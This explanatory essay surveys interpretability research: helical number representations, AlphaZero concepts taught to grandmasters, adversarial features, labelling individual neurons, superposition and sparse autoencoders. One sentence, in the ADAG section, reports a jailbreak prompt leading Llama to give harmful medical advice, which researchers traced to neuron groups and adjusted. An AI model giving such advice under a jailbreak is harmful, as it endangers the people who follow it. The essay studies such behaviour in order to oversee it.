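Circles are useful even for ordinary addition, which does not wrap around. For example, a number's position on a circle with a period of 10 gives its last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized language models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line, which tracks its size, and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

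To add 36 and 59, a model can use the clock method on each circle. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is six-tenths of the way around and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5. The line gives the rough size of the sum. This fits Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps through GPT-J, the model that was easiest to analyse. A helix for each input number first forms at that number's token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. To test this, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with a helix fitted to the right one, and measured how strongly the model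 moved towards the right answer. At the best layer, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the complete original activation, compared with 37 per cent for a polynomial.

The helix is only part of the representation. For multiplication by 1.5, division by 5 and a simple equation, an all-purpose statistical summary of the activations worked better than the helix, so the models probably use other structure as well for these tasks. Nikankin and colleagues offered a rival account of addition in 2024, claiming that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than with a single algorithm. If the collection is large, the models might be hard to understand because there are too many rules, even though each one is clear. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since a neuron that follows a circle with a period of 10 would appear to apply a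 rule about last digits.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

School trigonometry is enough to explain the clock. AlphaZero is a harder case because it plays chess better than any person, so some of what it has learned may be new even to experts. It never saw a human game, but the 2022 paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its activations. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in a domain as small as chess, because playing against itself under the rules was enough for AlphaZero to develop those concepts.

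Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that people do not have. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search gives a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the space of activations that satisfies

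v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ is the activation in a worse one. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose two steps of the preferred line give the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the same steps of the worse line give (1, 1) and (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) works, because it gives 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They also preferred directions with few entries other than zero, to remove anything irrelevant.

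This method can find such a direction without anyone knowing what it means, so it avoids the bias of looking only for familiar concepts. To improve the chance of finding new concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's own games varied in more independent directions than games between human grandmasters (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer).

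Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were of no use. Some matched known ideas, and others applied to only a single position. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero, choosing one that rarely made the same move as the finished program in positions that used the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

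They then tested the rest for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction, first from patterns in human games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always matched it better, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of every thousand candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. The novelty test is weak because it measures whether a pattern occurs in the positions that people reach, and a player could understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to use it.

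### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster got three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, and tried to find the best continuation. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any label or explanation, and tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

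| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks one of the first rules that players learn. After the sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn is on h6 but is lost if it isn't. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king,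 a plan the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use short-term threats to improve the long-term placement of pieces, but they admit that this description may be incomplete. They conjecture that people have fixed ideas about which considerations matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines these considerations more freely and gives less weight to the value of the pieces. If so, the elements would be familiar and only their combination new. Schut and colleagues count such combinations, as well as entirely new concepts, as knowledge that people lack.

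The results are encouraging, but the study was very small. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. However, scores improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and declined for two. With those results and that average, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. By that estimate, the improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

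It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random into sets of only four. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero in general, rather than these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly search for surprising ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question, but the study made that comparison only for the early version of AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

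The concepts on which the grandmasters improved are the best candidates here for the second kind of shortfall, concepts that are new to people but learnable. The five concepts on which they didn't improve could be impossible for people to learn, but four puzzles and one lesson are far too little evidence to show that. We also can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the selection favoured concepts that were easy to teach. How quickly a network learns a concept from examples may be a poor guide to whether a person can learn it, but it is a reasonable starting point.

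### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to recognise six human concepts in its activations, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's half. In the early layers, the better probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" as the network optimises for winning.

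The fall in accuracy shows that the probes could no longer find the human concepts, but it does not show that unfamiliar concepts had replaced them. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used control of the centre to choose that move, the information no longer has to be in a form that a probe can read. To find out what the deeper layers represent instead, researchers would need a method more like Schut and colleagues', followed by interventions on any concepts it found.

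Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, making memorised openings useless. The most accurate type of probe lost 4 to 11 percentage points when they trained it on standard chess and tested it on Chess960. They take this drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns without understanding the concepts, but the probe was trained only on standard positions and may have relied on cues that disappear when the pieces start elsewhere. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, which is better evidence that some of its knowledge is tied to familiar positions.

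Neither result tests Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien once networks pass human level. The conjecture is about how stronger networks differ from weaker ones, while Lomasov and colleagues compared the layers of a single network.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers may use patterns that people can't see, whereas the grandmasters could at least see the board. A photograph of a dog can be altered so slightly that nobody notices, yet a classifier will label it a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier is often responding to a real pattern that helps to tell cats from dogs, rather than malfunctioning, as many had thought.

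"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number that can be calculated from a picture, rather than as a direction in a network's activations. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature f is useful when y × f is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed to every picture. For example, ear shape might give an average of 0.5 that falls only to 0.4 after the worst small change, so it is robust. A faint texture might also give an average of 0.5, but if a small change can lower it to −1.5, the texture is useful and non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it doesn't account for what an adversary could do.

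Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful by building a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a random new label for each training picture and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered until the classifier labelled it a cat, then stored with the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a normally trained network.

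In a stricter version, the old label always determined the new one, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that learned to recognise dogs' ears from these pictures would then label dogs in the normal test as cats. The network could do well on that test only by relying mostly on the invisible patterns, and it still scored 43.7 per cent. On a set of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9 per cent with random labels and 64.4 per cent in the stricter version.

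Different networks seem to learn similar non-robust features, even though people cannot see them. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for another network.

Ilyas and colleagues write that no explanation of a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the network relies on non-robust features. If a network uses ears and an invisible texture to recognise a cat, an explanation that mentions only the ears will be plausible but incomplete. Methods that adjust an explanation to make sense to people would hide the texture. Ilyas and colleagues therefore recommend changing the training so that networks rely less on these features.

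### How strange are the patterns?

Several researchers have questioned parts of this account. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also change visible features, making a picture labelled "cat" very slightly more cat-like. He found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but it cannot easily explain the result of the stricter version, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples are malfunctions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both types exist, and their argument requires only that the useful type does.

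*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more serious objection, disputing that non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. On this view, these patterns may help a classifier match pictures to a fixed list of labels without carrying much information about cats or dogs. They would then be more like shortcuts than undiscovered concepts, but the classifier would still use them, so a faithful explanation would still have to include them.

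The patterns may also be less alien than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, recognisable parts of things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An adversary could alter a few pixels around the whiskers without changing how the whole animal looks. If this is right, much of what the classifier uses consists of familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form, as with addition on a circle.

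If some patterns do not fit this description, the relabelling experiment shows that they predict the label but not what they are. People cannot apply them by eye but may still be able to understand them, just as botanists can photograph and describe ultraviolet markings on flowers that people cannot see. A similar tool might make some non-robust features visible and teachable. Others might be sums of thousands of tiny correlations between pixels, each clear on its own but too many to follow together. Still others might be combinations that have no simpler description, and only these would be concepts beyond people. Research on modular addition and AlphaZero has not confirmed any such concept, but the image patterns might include one.

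## What can be learned from a single neuron?

The waves that a network uses to add numbers and the chess plans found in AlphaZero are patterns across many neurons. Networks would be much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one concept, because researchers could label the neurons one by one. Some neurons do seem to have a clear meaning, but many others respond to several unrelated things. Even labels that look convincing often fail when researchers test them.

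### Labels from examples and from a fixed list

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top ten excerpts are all about reinforcement learning, that becomes the label. With image networks, researchers can also start from a random picture and adjust its pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. This method can produce different pictures for the same neuron. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces three for one neuron, in which people might see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

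In both cases a person has to decide what the examples have in common, which is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step for image networks. They collected pictures with marked regions for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each neuron, they highlighted the 0.5 per cent of locations in the pictures where its activation was highest, and compared these with the regions for every concept:

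overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region.

Suppose a neuron highlights 100 squares, lamps cover 140 squares, and 10 squares are in both regions. Together the regions cover 230 squares, so the score is 10/230, or about 0.043. Bau and colleagues labeled a neuron with its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. If no other concept scored higher, this neuron would count as a lamp detector, even though lamps make up only a tenth of the area it highlights.

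However, a neuron can match a concept well and still score low. The highlighted area is only 0.5 per cent of the total, so if sky fills 10 per cent of the pictures, a neuron that responds only to sky can score at most 0.05. It helps to have people check the labels. In a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last of five layers, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic ones. These figures cover only the neurons that people had already found interpretable.

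Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in the space of activations. They took the 256 neurons of the last layer and rotated their activations at random, so that each new number was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it would give the same answers. But the new numbers matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons had. In this network, at least, human concepts match individual neurons far more often than chance would predict.

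Räz compares Network Dissection's reliance on a fixed list of concepts to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best of a limited set of hypotheses may still be false. A neuron that responds to an unfamiliar pattern will get either no label or the label of the listed concept that overlaps with it most.

### Labels written by a language model

A language model can label neurons in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The best-known early attempt is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model.

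In this method, GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation, such as "years, specifically four-digit years". It then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, without being given the actual values. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. OpenAI calculated the score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

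The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation covered most of what strongly activated the neuron. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, scored above 0.7. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and found interesting neurons that GPT-4 could not explain well. Scores were lower for larger models.

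GPT-4 is now several generations old and wrote worse explanations than people did, so some of these failures came from the labeller. OpenAI suggested two other causes that a better labeller might not remove. A neuron might represent many different concepts, or a single concept that people do not understand or have a word for, and a low score does not show which is the case.

Even a high score doesn't show how a neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activations perfectly in both cases.

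### Testing the labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence, to check whether the neuron responded to everything its label covered. They also searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron, to check whether it responded to anything outside the label.

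On average, a neuron responded to 64 per cent of the test inputs that fitted its label, and the label covered only 50 per cent of the inputs that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and one labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Within this group of labels, those that OpenAI's method scored higher did not perform better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

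Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The test can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that the test includes one is about 0.5 per cent, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

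The audit holds the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI set. OpenAI meant its labels to describe what activates a neuron strongly, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some of the inputs the labels missed may have activated the neuron only weakly. But weak activations also affect later layers, so a label that ignores them describes the neuron incompletely.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels could locate the neurons a model uses for a task. For example, GPT-2 can complete the sentence "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such swaps for tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, replacing different shares of the neurons in a layer. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than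 choosing them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better.

The swaps worked much better when Huang and colleagues ignored the labels and chose neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent of neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That 20 per cent was still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

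They also blame the vagueness of ordinary language. More than 30 per cent of all labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" is ambiguous because it might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. That would make the labels precise, but people would need training to read them.

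Another remedy is to let the labeller run experiments. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an AI agent that studies neurons in image networks. MAIA proposes an input, such as an edited picture, looks at the neuron's response and uses it to plan the next test. Such an agent could check whether a supposed plane detector also responds to shiny tubes, but only if the agent thought to test them.

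### The interpretability illusion

A neuron's label can also depend on which texts the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, an early language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through the model and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

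Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. To check that people weren't seeing patterns everywhere, they had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons and in 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions in the space of activations, which there is no reason to expect to have a meaning.

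Most of the illusion seems to come from the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same collection lie in the same region of the space, and those with similar content lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar in content. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a country probably stand near one another and share a style, but that style is not what "north" means, and it would be different in another country.

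Bolukbasi and colleagues did find a few meanings that carried over between collections of text, though most patterns held for only one kind of text. They divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed one in all four collections, but almost none would have done so by chance.

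### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Räz mentions a neuron that Goh and colleagues found in an image network, which responds to both cats and cars. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute polysemanticity to a shortage of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the space of activations.

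Suppose a network has to represent three features, cat, car and bee, with only two neurons. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. For example, cat could be (0.87, 0.5), car (−0.87, 0.5) and bee (0, −1), where the two numbers are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2. The activations can be negative here, as they can in many recent language models.

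To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the results. When only cat is on, the reading for cat is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 after rounding. The reading for car is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.5. The table shows the readings for several combinations:

| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Bee reading |
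|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bee | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat and bee | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is on, its reading is 1 and the others are negative. If the later layer sets negative numbers to zero, it recovers the feature perfectly. When two features are on, their readings each fall to 0.5. When all three are on, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were on.

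This arrangement works well only if the features are rarely on together. If each of the three is on for 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, at least one is on for about 3 per cent of inputs and two or more are on for only 0.03 per cent. The network can then represent a third feature with errors on only about one in a hundred of the inputs where any feature is on. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on for half of all inputs, and the arrangement would be useless. A network with thousands of neurons can use far more directions than it has neurons while keeping the overlap between any two directions small.

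Neuron 2 has the same activation, 0.5, for cats and for cars, so its top examples would be a mixture of the two, plus the occasional picture with both. No single word describes this mixture well, and an investigator who looked only at neuron 2 might settle for a vague label such as "common things in streets". The network can still distinguish cats from cars, because neuron 1 is positive for cats and negative for cars. As with the cold engine, a familiar concept can be read only from two neurons together.

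Superposition therefore gives an ordinary explanation for many neurons that look alien, but it does not show that every such neuron is a mixture of familiar concepts. A neuron that responds to cats and cars might instead track a single property that they share and that people have no word for. Researchers could test this by looking for directions in the activations that separate cats from cars and checking whether later layers use those directions separately. To do this on a large scale, they need a method that finds directions without requiring them to specify the concepts in advance. One such method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features.

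Another response is to give each neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a labeller who can give only one description has to generalise vaguely. Its system of language-model agents breaks a broad explanation into smaller ones, groups these into separate meanings and revises them to fit the neuron's activations. Neuron 2 would then have the labels "cat" and "car", which is an improvement, but a researcher still could not tell from the labels which of the two was present when the neuron activated.

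### Freiesleben's case against single neurons

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts, along with others that people do not use. He objects to the assumption that they keep each concept in its own neuron. On his definition, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and only if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

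He argues that Network Dissection gives only weak evidence for the first condition. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an overlap score of about 0.3, and the threshold for counting a match is very low, at 0.04. In the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any neuron, while up to 37 neurons matched "airplane". The method highlights only a small area, which may explain some of the low scores but not why so many neurons share one label.

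The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In a later study by Bau's group, removing neurons had little effect on overall performance, but it reduced performance on the related class of pictures by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben expects that a network would still recognise aeroplanes fairly well with all 37 of its aeroplane neurons removed. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained networks while discouraging neurons from responding to particular classes. This sometimes improved performance, so a network does not need class-specific neurons to perform well.

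Redundant pathways may explain why the losses were so small, but that would still count against the idea of one neuron per concept, because the concept would be stored in several places. Freiesleben says he would accept that a network represents human concepts in single neurons if someone showed him that individual neurons respond to those concepts and that removing those neurons destroys the concepts' role in the network's predictions.

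### The recent case for neurons

Several recent studies have found neurons more useful than these criticisms suggest, partly because of better labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized language model. Their method follows OpenAI's but generates many candidate labels for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. For one neuron, the label "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

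They also labelled high positive and low negative activations separately. One neuron responds in one direction to places around Seattle and Portland and in the other to words such as "eastern" and "east coast". On a sample of neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. Labelling the whole model would cost roughly $21,000, at about 4.6 cents per neuron.

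These scores do not resolve Huang and colleagues' objection, because Choi and colleagues tested each label on twenty top excerpts and only five random ones. A label that is slightly too broad can therefore still score well. Choi and colleagues also point out that some behaviour depends on moderate neuron activations, which their labels may not describe.

Experiments on what neurons do provide stronger evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies of circuits measured the wrong numbers. Their standard for comparison was the mixture of neurons' activations that a transformer layer adds to the token's list. Steps such as setting negative totals to zero treat each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but nothing similar encourages them to line up with the entries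 of the mixture. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixture.

This distinction may also explain part of the BERT illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the word "neurons" for the 768 entries in a list from BERT's last layer, taken after such mixing. That would make it less surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful.

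Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept only the most important ones and replaced the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they replaced only those 200, the preference almost disappeared. These are the two usual tests of a circuit, although the task was simple. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built with sparse autoencoders.

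Arora and colleagues then returned to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In Llama, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any group except the one for "state" changed the model's answer.

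Arora and colleagues could make the model name a state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions by changing how strongly one neuron activated. The neuron was labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron like this in GPT-2, but they had chosen neurons by their labels or by the words that activated them. Arora and colleagues first measured which neurons affected the answer and only then read the labels. The neuron comes close to meeting Freiesleben's challenge, at least for one step in one kind of question.

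Most of the circuit is harder to interpret. The 23 neurons were chosen by hand because their labels made sense, but 234 others also mattered. Even some of the chosen neurons fit their group only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words that end in "un". These neurons presumably contribute to the right answer together with others. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

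*ADAG*, a follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), suggests that a label based on nearby words will often miss what activates a neuron. They traced the strongest activations of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama back to the earlier tokens that caused them. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the effect only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depended increasingly on text further back, so a reader who looked only at the highlighted words would not see what had activated the neurons.

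ADAG therefore describes each neuron by the tokens that activate it and by the answers it makes more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write a label for each group. For eight groups in the capitals task, the automatic labels predicted which tokens activated a group about as well as human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. The automatic labels were better at predicting a group's effect on the answer, at 0.81 against 0.65. ADAG also found groups of neurons behind Llama's harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Adjusting those groups changed the model's behaviour.

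ADAG's labels describe what a group of neurons does in a particular task, so they can't be used to look up what a neuron does across the whole model. The same neuron might belong to a different group, with a different label, when the model writes code. Task-specific labels may be enough for overseeing a particular behaviour, and they don't require finding one meaning that covers everything a neuron responds to.

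Developers could also train networks to have neurons that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models in which most weights are fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits for simple tasks often contain neurons that match natural concepts, with connections that are easy to follow. But sparser weights also make the models less capable.

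## Do sparse features recover the network's own concepts?

Models with few connections have neurons that are easier to interpret, but they are less capable, so many researchers look for interpretable units inside ordinary models. Since 2023, their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, so a sparse autoencoder could find a concept that people lack. But it is hard to tell whether the features are the network's own or come partly from the method.

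### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, a list of numbers from one place in the network, and computes a much longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature also has a direction d in the space of activations. To rebuild the activation, the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its number in z and adds up the results, plus a constant c:

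x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + c.

Over a large collection of activations, training makes the following quantity as small as it can:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ...).

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is zero when the copy is perfect. The rest is a penalty on z that encourages the autoencoder to use few features, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

The two-neuron network represents cat by the direction (0.87, 0.5), car by (−0.87, 0.5) and bee by (0, −1). Suppose an autoencoder has found these directions and uses them both to read the activation and to rebuild it, with b and c at zero. For a picture of a cat, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into z = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds the activation exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1. A researcher sees one active feature, "cat", instead of two ambiguous neurons.

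The activation for a picture with both a cat and a car is harder to copy. It is (0, 1), the readings give z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the copy is (0, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1, so the loss is 0.35.

The penalty also tends to make active features too weak. With the cat alone, for example, lowering z from 1 to 0.95 would slightly reduce the loss. Later designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on size and keeps only the k largest numbers in z. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold and sets anything below it to zero.

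### The early successes

Anthropic reported the first major success in 2023, using a one-layer transformer. The features were much easier to label than the neurons. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to Arabic script or legal language. In 2024, the company trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature therefore had a clear label, and its effect on the output matched that label.

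Many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model. With a complete list, they might be able to check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope assumes there is one objective way to divide a network into features and that sparse autoencoders can find it.

### Larger dictionaries and different features

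If a network had one true list of features, a large enough dictionary should contain it, and an even larger one should add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2, and two for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. They added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's copies of the activations improved, the feature carried information that the dictionary had lacked. If the copies got worse, the feature duplicated information that was already there.

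Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, predicted the result well. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the copies. The dictionary with 768 features was incomplete, because it lacked 657 such features that the dictionary with 1,536 had, including one for the phrase "make sure".

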